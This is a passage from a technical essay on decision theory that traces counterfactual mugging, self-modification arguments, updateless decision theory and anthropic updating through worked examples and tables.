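| Before Omega copies her | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| After the copy, before she learns the result | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| After she learns that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

In the middle row, the causal theorist reasons that nothing she does now can alter the copy, so changing would not affect her chance of the reward and would add a 50% chance of paying $100. The evidential theorist still treats changing as evidence that the copy would pay too, so she still counts the $10,000. The wiki entry calls this correlation between her choice and the copy's a questionable assumption, because an evidential theorist need not believe in it. Writers on the problem usually just stipulate it.

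Updating alone turns an agent against the change only in the bottom row. In the middle row, the causal theorist has already turned against it before she knows anything about the coin, because she can no longer influence part of what she wanted to.

A problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* isolates this second source of disagreement. A causal decision theorist is about to be copied and then play a game against her copy. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Before the copying, she wants to make herself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If she misses that chance, and she and the copy can each change only themselves afterwards, neither will, since neither can affect the other. Her preferences stay the same throughout, and she receives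 no news about an uncertain event. Soares and Fallenstein say that her "optimization target" has drifted, by which they mean her preferences together with her way of working out what would happen if she acted differently.

### Yudkowsky's use of the argument

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, made reflective consistency a test for decision theories and distinguished it from dynamic consistency. An agent can be dynamically inconsistent and unable to do anything about it, like a person who knows in the evening that she will oversleep. An agent that foresees the conflict and can rewrite itself is also reflectively inconsistent, as in the five steps above.

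Yudkowsky argued that causal and evidential decision theorists who could modify themselves would, on certain problems, choose to imitate someone who follows his timeless decision theory. A timeless decision theorist chooses as if she were determining the result of a calculation everywhere it is run, including inside a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, she takes only the opaque box and wouldn't want to modify herself beforehand.

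Counterfactual mugging was harder for him. In 2009 he had said that he had no general theory under which the agent pays. An agent who updates on tails isn't helped by treating her choice as the result of a shared calculation, because she no longer gives any weight to how that calculation affects the heads branch. Before the toss, she would therefore want to rewrite herself, just as the causal and evidential theorists would.

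The five steps prove that updating is not reflectively stable for an agent who expects such problems and can easily change herself, since she won't approve of continuing to update. Proving that paying after tails is rational would take a further principle, for instance that an act is rational whenever it was rational to make oneself perform it. Parfit rejected such principles when he said that the hitchhiker could have good reason to become someone who acts irrationally. An updating agent can accept all five steps, make the change, and still believe that she is arranging to do something foolish tomorrow to get a good bet today.

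### Fallenstein's limit on how far back to go

Fallenstein took a position close to this in an April 2010 post, *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*. On Fallenstein's account, the best act given yesterday's information really does differ from the best act given today's. But an agent who always takes the best act given her latest information gets poor results. She should instead keep acting on the information she has at one particular time, because she would rewrite herself to do so if she could. This reason doesn't justify ignoring what she knew before the change.

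In the post's example, someone is building an AI. A million years ago, Omega calculated a remote digit of pi. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the AI would press a certain button. If it predicted that the AI would not press it, Omega destroyed the Earth at once. Otherwise, it spared the Earth and turned the star Alpha Centauri purple. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button.

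Someone who didn't know whether the digit was odd or even would want an AI that presses. Either policy saves humanity in one of the two cases, but with pressing, the disaster in the other case comes a million years later. The AI's builder, however, can work out that the digit is odd, because she is alive and Alpha Centauri is not purple. If she builds an AI that judges policies from the standpoint of someone ignorant of the digit, it will destroy humanity for the sake of a case she already knows is impossible. Fallenstein concluded that she should have the AI start from what she knows now and be updateless only about what she has yet to learn. Fallenstein conceded that starting at an arbitrary moment is less elegant than being consistent "all the way from the big bang on".

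Some readers objected that Omega's prediction would already take the builder's reasoning into account. If the digit were even, Omega would be predicting an AI whose builder reasons that she is alive and that the digit must therefore be odd. Omega would then predict that the AI does not press, and the Earth would be destroyed. Her reasoning is sound whenever she is there to carry it out, but Omega can predict its result even when she is not.

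Fallenstein later changed position on similar grounds, using a version that replaces the digit with a coin Omega tossed a million years ago. On the opposite result, Omega would have made the sky green. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have gained by rewriting herself to pay. In 2010 Fallenstein had taken this as a reason to refuse. Fallenstein later argued that, if the coin had landed the other way, people who see a blue sky would exist only as possibilities, but Omega could still predict their choices and reward or penalise the real people accordingly. Merely possible people would reason exactly as real ones do, so the real ones cannot be the only ones who refuse. This argument does not rely on self-modification, since nobody in the story has an earlier self who would have wanted the change.

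### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein give a case in which an agent that binds itself avoids an ordinary loss, so the argument for binding oneself doesn't depend on cases where an agent pays for a reward it can no longer get. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost both the system and himself at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after he releases it, and the system can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He is very averse to risk, so he releases it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

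After the release, a system that follows causal decision theory pays the $100 million because refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. A system that would refuse never faces the demand. So before the researcher has the code, the system would pay to bind itself to refuse, up to $100 million if it were certain that he would otherwise attack.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes misjudges the system. If there is a probability e that he mistakenly attacks a system that refuses, that system loses an average of 150e million dollars. A system that always pays, and that he always attacks, loses 100 million. Refusing is therefore better as long as e is below two thirds.

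This case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker more than counterfactual mugging. The probability of receiving the demand depends on the policy, so independence fails, and the system that adopts the better policy is normally the one that benefits. The case also shows that an agent can want to rewrite itself to refuse a demand as easily as to pay. Soares and Fallenstein add that evidential decision theory is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

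### Son of X

Decision theorists use the name "Son of X" for the agent that a follower of decision theory X would turn itself into. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, describes the change as a meta-commitment. The agent can't list every problem she might meet, so she makes one commitment that covers them all. In each problem, she will act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act if she had known about it at the time of the change.

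Nesov stipulates that his agent has no warning of the deal, so she can't sign a contract about it. A general commitment of this kind doesn't require a warning. If she had become a Son of X a year earlier, without thinking of Omega, and Omega had scanned her and tossed its coin after that, she would pay. She would judge the coin by what she believed a year ago, together with a description of the deal, and on that basis heads and tails were equally likely.

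An agent who has made no such change by the time Omega tells her that the coin landed tails can still become a Son of X, but her successor will refuse to pay. It will ignore only what it learns after the change, and it starts out knowing the result of this toss. Stastny makes the same point about an agent "born into" the problem, who never had a chance to commit herself before learning the result.

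Meacham's cohesive strategies have no such gap, because they use the agent's initial credences whether or not she ever made a commitment. An agent who follows the evidential version pays even if she first considers the question after tails, provided those initial credences make the bet a good one. Son of X doesn't require a theory of which credences count as initial, because it uses the ones she has when she rewrites herself. But its behavior then depends on when she does so. Two people with the same values and the same evidence about the coin can respond differently to Omega because they rewrote themselves on different days.

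### A prediction made before the change

Suppose Omega scans the agent on Monday and uses the scan to predict what she will do, including any change she will make to herself. On Tuesday she becomes a Son of X. On Wednesday Omega tosses the coin, which lands tails, and asks her for $100. She learns the result after the change, so her successor ignores the result. But the prediction was already fixed when she changed herself.

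If she was a causal decision theorist on Tuesday, she reasoned that no successor she could design would affect Monday's prediction. A successor that pays in this case would lose $50 on average and gain nothing, so she designed one that refuses. Son of causal decision theory keeps its money on Wednesday, although it would have paid if Omega had scanned it after the change.

If she was an evidential decision theorist, she took her choice of successor as evidence of what Omega had predicted. Her calculation was then the same as it is before the toss in the original problem, so Son of evidential decision theory can pay as long as Omega predicts at least slightly better than chance. It would refuse if she had thought her choice of successor told her almost nothing about the prediction, or if Omega had tossed the coin on Monday and told her the result before she made the change.

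*Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, describes the same division in Newcomb's problem for causal decision theory (CDT). If Omega examines the successor itself, the successor takes only the first box. If Omega examined the original agent and worked out from that what successor it would produce, the successor takes both. The successor's choice depends on whether Omega's knowledge is an effect of the change, not on when Omega makes the prediction. If Omega scans the agent on Monday, before the change, and waits until Friday to predict from that scan, it is still relying on information from before the change, so the successor takes both boxes.

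This can be expensive. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher with the virus has a copy of the system's original source code. The system can modify itself after he gets the copy but before he decides whether to attack, and he knows this. If it would make itself refuse to pay, he could deduce that from the original code and would leave it alone. But a system that follows causal decision theory assumes it can't affect his prediction. If he attacks, it will lose $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so it doesn't make the modification. The researcher predicts this from the code, so he attacks.

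Soares and Fallenstein note that if the system is certain his prediction will lead him to attack, it would pay $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse, because refusing would cost it an extra $50 million. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, because its original code is older than any change it could make. They use the case to argue that the designers of an AI system can't rely on it to correct its own decision theory. A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself will do better in problems that begin after the change, but it will keep its old weakness in those that began earlier.

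Later rewrites don't remove the weakness either. According to Arbital, if a Son of causal decision theory creates further agents, they all treat as decisive the moment when the first agent decided to write new code. Each agent considers whether Omega's knowledge of it is an effect of that decision, however long ago it was made.

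## 2009 to 2023: choosing a policy from a fixed prior

A Son of causal decision theory always treats the day it was rewritten as special, because it ignores only what it has learned since then. An agent that had judged its policies by a fixed prior from the start would not need rewriting, so it would have no such day. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov posed counterfactual mugging. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT.

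### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program called S. S takes as input X, a string of bits recording all the AI's memories and sensory data, and outputs a decision, Y. The physical world is also a program, and it runs S as a subroutine. The AI may not know which program describes its world, so S comes with a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. It also comes with a utility function that ranks the ways these programs might run. If the AI's preferences about one world-program don't depend on what happens in another, they can be split into a weight for each program and a utility for each way it might run. The weights are the AI's prior, and they stay the same whatever input S receives.

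When S receives X, it considers each output Y it could return and estimates how the world-programs would run if it did. Some consequences are direct, since any program that calls S with X will receive Y. Others are logical. If a world-program contains a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, then S's answer also determines that subroutine's answer. S's answer affects a predictor who studies S and works out what it will do in the same way.

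McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the rule out formally. Let E be a complete history of how all the world-programs run, and U(E) its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E would be the history if S returned Y on receiving X. The expected utility of returning Y is then

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all the histories, and S returns the Y with the highest total. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition". An agent needs one because it usually can't calculate exactly how every world-program would run. He left open how an agent should form beliefs of this sort, and also how anyone could translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

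An updating agent that received X would give zero weight to every world-program in which S never receives X, and rescale the other weights. Dai's algorithm leaves all the weights unchanged. When comparing outputs, it can ignore a world-program that never calls S with X, but only if the program is also logically independent of what S returns on X. Ignoring such a program saves computation and can't change which output is best. An updating agent ignores programs that never call S with X even when they depend logically on what S returns on X.

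### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging takes the coin toss result as its input and tracks the AI's money. It has three steps.

1. The balance starts at $100.
2. If the coin landed tails, the program calls S with the input "tails". If S returns "give $100", the program subtracts $100.
3. If the coin landed heads, the program calls a subroutine that predicts what S would return on the input "tails". If the prediction is "give $100", the program adds $10,000.

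The AI gives each result a weight of one half and, for simplicity, values money in proportion to its amount. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are as follows.

| Result of the toss | S pays on "tails" | S refuses on "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | $0 | $100 |
| Heads | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

Suppose S has just received the input "tails". An updating agent would discard the program's run on heads, because S never receives that input there. But the predictor's answer in the heads run depends on what S returns on "tails", so Dai's algorithm has to count that run, and S pays. Averaged over both runs, paying yields $4,950 more than refusing, which is what a policy of paying was worth before the toss.

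Dai doesn't say how the predictor works. He requires only that it be sufficiently more likely to predict payment if S pays than if S doesn't. At these stakes, being right slightly more than 50.5% of the time is enough.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) suggests thinking of UDT as a utilitarian policy towards one's possible selves. The self who sees tails gives up some money because the self who sees heads gains more.

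### One response or a whole policy

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time. Write o for the observation, a for an action, u for utility and E for an expected value calculated from the prior. An evidential decision theorist who has updated chooses the action that maximises

E(u | o, and I do a)

whereas, in Demski and colleagues' notation put into words, UDT 1.0 chooses the action that maximises

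E(u | my response to o is a)

The observation, o, appears in both formulas. In the updating agent's formula, o is a fact about the world that excludes some branches. In the UDT 1.0 formula, o is only part of a description of the agent, which can be true of her even in branches where she never observes o. For example, the description "would pay on tails" can be true of her when the coin lands heads.

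UDT 1.0 doesn't hold fixed the agent's other responses or her beliefs about them, so she has to estimate what she would do after other observations. Demski and colleagues show how this can go wrong. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases her memory of the choice, tells her this is the second time, and asks her again. She gets $10 if she presses green twice, $5 if she presses red twice, and nothing otherwise. She knows these rules throughout.

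Let g be the probability she gives to pressing green on the other occasion, and suppose she doesn't treat her present choice as evidence about it. Pressing green is then worth 10g dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g), so red is better whenever g is below one third. An agent who expects to press red on the other occasion will therefore press red on this one. She makes the same calculation both times, so her expectation is correct and she ends up with $5. If the experimenter didn't tell her which occasion it was, she would have the same observation both times, so a single response would determine both choices, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

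Dai had assumed that choosing each response well would produce the best overall policy, because the agent would take account of correlations between her choices. Strong correlation would help in the button game. If pressing green now made it certain that she would press green the other time, and likewise for red, she would be comparing $10 with $5. But in February 2010 Dai published a counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B, and they win only if they choose differently. A copy has no reason to prefer either option if it thinks its choice is perfectly correlated with the other's, since it then expects to lose whatever it picks, or if it thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, since its chance of winning is then the same either way.

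His solution, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy π by maximising

E(u | my policy is π)

and then performs whatever action that policy assigns to the current observation. In the button game, the agent compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green on both occasions. In the game with two copies, the policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" both win. The copies do the same calculation, so they arrive at the same policy as long as they break the tie in the same way.

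In McAllister's version, the calculation that selects the policy doesn't use the input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to calculate an expected utility again. But there can be very many policies to compare. With twenty possible observations and two actions for each, UDT 1.0 would have to evaluate at most forty responses, while UDT 1.1 would have to compare more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that selects all its responses in one computation, so they consider UDT 1.0 the more promising starting point.

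### Why the agent has no reason to rewrite herself

The day before the toss, the updating agent wanted to change herself because she predicted she would refuse to pay after tails. An agent who follows UDT 1.1 predicts that she will pay, so turning herself into someone who pays would gain her nothing. If the change costs f dollars, it is worth −f dollars to her.

The same reasoning applies to other problems. Today she ranks policies by V(π) = E(u | my policy is π), using her prior. Tomorrow, after observing o, she still ranks them by V with the same prior, so she chooses the same policy and takes the action it prescribes after o. Any successor she could design would also follow some policy, and no policy has a higher V than the one she will follow without rewriting herself. This assumes that rewriting herself matters only through what she then does. If someone paid agents for having different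 code, she would have a reason to change hers. Demski and colleagues turned the argument into a proof in 2025, using an assumption that rules out such payments.

Her view of the matter also stays the same after the toss. For the updating agent, becoming someone who pays is worth $4,950 the day before and −$100 once she has seen tails. For the updateless agent, becoming someone who refuses is worth −$4,950 on both days. Suppose that after tails someone threatens to turn her into a refuser before she can answer Omega, and that Omega's prediction takes this into account. She would give up f dollars to prevent it as long as

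0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × ($100 + f) > 0

which means any amount below $9,900. So she would spend thousands of dollars to protect her willingness to lose another hundred, on a day when she can see that the coin landed tails. Anyone who thinks that the heads branch stopped mattering when the coin landed will find this absurd. The calculation won't persuade them otherwise, because it uses the probabilities that they have abandoned.

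An agent who chooses from a fixed prior can still want to change how she chooses. In the button game, a UDT 1.0 agent who expects to press red twice expects to win $5. Pressing green both times would win her $10, so before her first choice she would pay up to $5 to make herself do that. Demski and colleagues point out that such problems give a UDT 1.0 agent an incentive to turn herself into something closer to UDT 1.1.

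An agent can also refuse to pay Omega and still not want to rewrite itself. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered an AI that always does what its creator would have wanted, which one reader called "pass the buck" decision theory. The AI works out what its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, would have written in a table listing a response to every possible input. Such a table is a complete policy, but its entries depend on the creator's decision theory. A causal decision theorist who thinks that Omega has already made its prediction would write "refuse" next to "tails", since nothing she writes can affect the prediction. Dai conjectured that an AI built this way by a causal decision theorist would be reflectively consistent. It would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, but it would defect against another AI in a single game where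 neither could read the other's code.

### The card game

In Garrabrant's card game, Alice loses the square of the probability that Bob, the second player, gives to her card being high. An updateless agent in Alice's position keeps the card secret. Bob does best to state his true belief, because if he states a probability p, he loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he knows Alice's policy, her losses are as follows.

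| Policy | Loss on a high card | Loss on a low card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only low cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show only high cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |

Every policy except the first tells Bob what the card is, whether or not she shows it to him.

Secrecy is better even if the two cards aren't equally likely. If the card is high with probability h, Bob says h when he knows nothing, and she loses h² dollars. If he always finds out, she loses a dollar with probability h, for an average loss of h dollars. Since h² is smaller than h whenever h is strictly between zero and one, she should always keep the secret. For example, if nine cards in ten are high, she loses 81 cents with secrecy and an average of 90 cents with disclosure.

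If Alice updates on seeing a low card, she shows it, since that costs her nothing. An agent following UDT 1.1 picks the first policy in the table, so it hides the card and loses 25 cents for certain.

UDT 1.0 nearly always gives the right answer here too. Let r be Alice's estimate of the probability that she would hide a high card. Averaged over both deals, hiding a low card costs her 0.25r + 0.5(1 − r), and showing it costs 0.5. Hiding is better unless r is zero, in which case the two are equally good. So she can go wrong only if she is certain that she would show a high card, whereas in the button game she went wrong just by thinking she would probably press red.

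### Using evidence without updating

Dai gave an example to show that an agent whose prior never changes can still learn from experience as well as any Bayesian. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red. For each draw, it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came out, so it loses more points the more confident it was in the wrong color.

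The world-programs are the 10! orders in which the balls could be drawn, and their weights stay equal throughout. The input to S is the list of colors drawn so far, so a policy assigns a prediction to every such list. The best policy is to output the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball, S outputs 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would give after conditioning on the first draw.

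The AI's response to the list "red" affects the score only in world-programs where the first ball is red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is red too. The best prediction under the prior is therefore the one that scores best across those programs, even though S never set the weights of the others to zero. An AI that always said one half would score −10 over the ten draws. The best policy scores about −7.98 whatever the order of the colors, because it gives each of the 252 possible sequences an overall probability of 1/252.

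Demski and colleagues combine this kind of learning with counterfactual mugging. Omega uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and lets the agent watch several demonstration flips before the official toss. The price is $10 and the prize is $100. Whether the demonstration flips should affect the agent's decision depends on how Omega makes its prediction when the official toss lands heads.

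Suppose Omega considers only what she would have done after the flips she actually saw. Let t be the probability of tails given those flips. Paying after those flips is worth 100(1 − t) − 10t dollars, so she should pay if t is below 10/11. If every bias was equally likely at the start, t is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k tails in n demonstration flips. After eight tails in eight flips, t is 0.9, paying is worth $1, and she should pay. After nine in nine, t is exactly 10/11, and paying is worth the same as refusing. After ten in ten, t is about 0.917, and she should refuse.

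Suppose instead that on heads Omega considers all the demonstrations she might have seen, and awards the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying. Before the demonstration, heads and tails are equally likely. If a particular series of flips has probability P(e), a policy of paying after it adds

P(e) × (0.5 × $100 − t × $10)

to her expected winnings. The amount in brackets is at least $40 even if the flips make tails practically certain, so she should pay whatever she has seen. Ten tails in a row no longer give her a reason to refuse, because paying after them raises her chance of the prize in branches where the demonstration went differently.

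An updating agent refuses to pay in both versions because she has seen the result of the official toss. The updateless agent ignores that result in both versions, and she uses the demonstration flips only when Omega uses them to make its prediction.

Demski and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the expected utility of a response into one term for each possible observation, as in the formula that shows when updating is the best plan. If a response in one branch has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the branches and on expected utility in the others, the agent can choose it as though she had updated. These are the independence and separability conditions, applied to one branch at a time. She behaves like an updater wherever they hold, as they do for the barometer and the urn. Dai had described similar conditions in November 2009.

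### Choosing a rule and still updating

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in UDT. One, which they call policy selection, is to compare policies instead of actions and then follow the best one. In the example of the virus that will crash the market, a system that selects policies first works out that the best policy is to refuse demands of this kind. When it then observes that the researcher has released the virus, it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein remark that the system behaves as if it couldn't tell whether it was facing a real virus or was part of the researcher's prediction.

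They trace policy selection to David Gauthier's 1994 work and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's paper about Eve and the apple. The second attribution is a little generous, because those three defended Eve's separate choices.

The other idea, which underlies Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, is that an agent chooses the output of her algorithm wherever it is run. Policy selection doesn't imply this. A causal decision theorist who selects policies refuses the researcher's ordinary demand, but she still pays in retro blackmail, because there the researcher works from a copy of her original code, which no later policy can affect.

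*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) showed that even the term "policy selection" is ambiguous. A causal graph represents a situation as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's *decision rule*, which is her policy when the problem has only one decision. An accurate predictor responds to the rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the prediction as well as to the act.

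They apply this to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 99% of the time and puts a million dollars in the second box if it predicts that the agent, seeing that box full, would take only that box. Agents that update would take both boxes, and they win $11,000 on average. An agent committed to taking only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty, wins $990,010 on average.

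Suppose the agent chooses a rule instead of an act, but still conditions on what she sees. She sees that the box is full, so a rule of taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 and a rule of taking both is worth $1,001,000. She chooses the rule of taking both, just as she would have chosen the act. In counterfactual mugging, she would evaluate the rules given that the coin landed tails, so the rule of paying would be worth −$100. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observations would behave differently if she chose rules instead of acts.

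Giving up conditioning doesn't help by itself either, at least for a causal decision theorist. If she ignores what she sees in the boxes but still evaluates the physical act, she supposes that the act changes while the rule and the prediction stay the same, so taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead. To act as she would have committed to act, she has to both choose a rule and stop conditioning on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

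UDT 1.0 meets both requirements even though it chooses one response at a time. Its formula uses the prior to evaluate a supposition about part of the agent's rule, namely that her response to o is a.

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they are updateful or updateless and by whether they connect a choice with its results evidentially, causally or functionally. Functional theories use logical dependence in place of physical causation. They are named after Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which is updateless under this classification. The last column of the table covers the game in which an agent and her exact copy each cooperate or defect.

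| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, second one full | Game against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

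All three updateful theories take both transparent boxes, and all three updateless theories take only one. Updatelessness makes no difference in the game against a copy, where the players observe nothing before they choose. A causal decision theorist defects in that game whether or not she updates, because she thinks changing her own rule would not change her copy's.

Logical dependence leads her to cooperate, but MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn from observation or experiment what depends logically on her decision rule. An updateless evidential theory avoids this problem because it needs only correlations between decision rules and outcomes. They think it is probably an adequate substitute, since the two approaches seem to give different answers only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

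## 2009 to 2024: attempts to reach the same choices while still updating

An updateless agent pays Omega because she ignores the news that the coin landed tails. Many people find that hard to accept, and several writers have looked for reasons to pay that still hold for an agent who takes the news into account. Such an agent might doubt the news, because she could be a simulation that Omega is running. She might believe it but still care about what happens in the branch where the coin lands heads. Or she might update by a different rule, which keeps track of the value at stake in branches that did not occur.

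### Perhaps she is the simulation

Nesov's agent knows that she is real. Suppose instead that she can't tell. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs one simulation of her, tells it that the coin landed tails, and gives the real agent the reward if the simulation agrees to pay. Someone who hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. The simulation's payment costs no real money and causes the real agent to get the reward, so even a causal decision theorist values paying at

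0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

which is also what the policy was worth before the toss.

This reasoning works even for an agent who never had a chance to commit in advance. But it works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes how that could fail. To predict an agent that wants paperclips, Omega could run the same algorithm with a desire for staplers instead, and a causal decision theorist in that simulation would have no reason to earn paperclips. Stastny also notes that the argument subtly conflicts with Omega's honesty, since Omega tells the simulated agent something false.

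In 2009, a participant in a LessWrong discussion found a more serious problem by changing the numbers. Omega now asks for $101 on tails and pays only $100 on heads, and on heads it runs two simulations instead of one. A policy of paying loses 50 cents per game on average. But someone who hears "tails" could be either of the two simulations or the real agent. If she thinks each is equally likely, she has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation, and paying seems to be worth

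2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

so she pays, and if she plays often she steadily loses money.

The two simulations together earn one prize, but each takes credit for all of it. If each took credit for half, or $50, paying would be worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, and she would refuse. So she can correct the mistake by changing either the probability of 2/3 or how much credit each simulation takes.

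### The probability of being each copy

A *self-locating* probability is the probability an agent gives to being a particular one of the observers who might exist. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), where EDT stands for evidential decision theory, sets out three rules for updating on self-locating evidence. The *self-indication assumption* favours a possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence. The *self-sampling assumption* with a wide reference class favours a world in proportion to the share of its observers who have that evidence. With a minimal reference class, it only excludes worlds in which nobody has it.

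In the $101 game, one observer hears "tails" if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, both simulations hear "tails" but the real agent does not. An evidential decision theorist treats her own payment as evidence that every copy pays, so she multiplies the whole prize by the probability of heads.

| Rule | Probability of heads after hearing "tails" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 2/3 | $33.00 |
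| Self-sampling, wide class | 2/5 | −$20.60 |
| Self-sampling, minimal class | 1/2 | −$0.50 |

Only the minimal class gives the value the policy had before the toss. With the wide class she also refuses, but she would still refuse if the prize were $120 and the price $100, when paying gains $10 on average.

A causal decision theorist needs the self-indication assumption instead. Suppose the prize is $150, the price is $100, and Omega follows the answer of one of its two simulations, chosen at random. A policy of paying is worth $25. A simulation's payment raises the real agent's expected prize by only $75, because half the time Omega follows the other simulation. With self-indication, paying is worth 2/3 × $75 − 1/3 × $100, or about $16.67, so she pays. She would refuse with the minimal class, because paying would then be worth −$12.50.

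An agent whose rule for updating her probabilities doesn't suit her decision theory can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes an example from Rachael Briggs. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. They then put her to sleep and wake her once on heads or twice on tails, and she can't remember any earlier awakening. Each time she wakes, they offer a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is favourable. When she wakes, self-indication gives tails a probability of 2/3. An evidential decision theorist expects to make the same choice on both awakenings, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin landed. A causal decision theorist with the same probabilities counts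 only one $6 win, so she turns down the waking bet.

The essay nevertheless defends the evidential agent who updates this way. If she can, she will commit on Sunday to refusing the later bet. Otherwise, she wakes up believing that tails is likely enough to make the bet worthwhile, and according to the essay, she makes no mistake by taking it. The essay also argues that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory one follows or how much one cares about other people. That is a reasonable view of belief, but the agent would still want to modify herself. In the $101 game, she would pay up to 50 cents beforehand to become someone who refuses.

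The minimal class removes that wish only under certain conditions. According to the essay, an evidential decision theorist who uses it chooses the best policy if the agents in her exact situation are the same agents who act as she does, and if she cares about their payoffs as much as her own.

Her choice can also depend on bystanders. In another case from the 2009 discussion, Omega predicts without simulating anyone, but the agent has a penniless friend called Bill. If the coin lands heads, Bill creates a copy of her and gives it the experience of being asked for money after tails. What the copy does has no effect on Omega. But hearing "tails" no longer rules out heads, so an evidential decision theorist who uses the minimal class assigns paying a value of $4,950 and pays. Without Bill, she would refuse. A causal decision theorist refuses either way, because paying Bill achieves nothing.

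### What causal decision theory can achieve with modified beliefs

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked whether an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can always match the policy that is best before the problem begins by changing only her self-locating beliefs. Their agent may randomise, so her policy is a set of probabilities for her actions. A *dependence function* describes how each other part of the world, such as a predictor, responds to this policy. They judge policies evidentially, so they take the predictor's response into account even if the agent can't cause it.

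A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere sees no gain in acting differently on this one occasion. The starting point is a self-locating rule called Generalised Thirding, also known as the self-indication assumption. In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best policy is always ratifiable under this rule if everything that responds to the agent's policy is an exact copy of her.

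Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors that aren't copies of the agent. They assume that the predictor responds with the same probabilities as a process that draws a fixed number of actions from the agent's policy and applies a rule to them. This holds if and only if the probability of each response can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. The agent can then treat each draw as a simulation and consider that she might be that simulation. They prove that the ratifiable policies are exactly those for which shifting a little probability toward any action doesn't raise expected utility under the prior, to first order. The best policy is always among them.

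Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. If the agent pays with probability x and Omega predicts correctly with probability a, it predicts payment with probability

F(x) = ax + (1 − a)(1 − x)

and neither coefficient is negative. At the original stakes, expected utility slopes upward towards paying if a exceeds 0.505, so paying for certain is then the only ratifiable policy. It is also the policy an updateless agent would choose.

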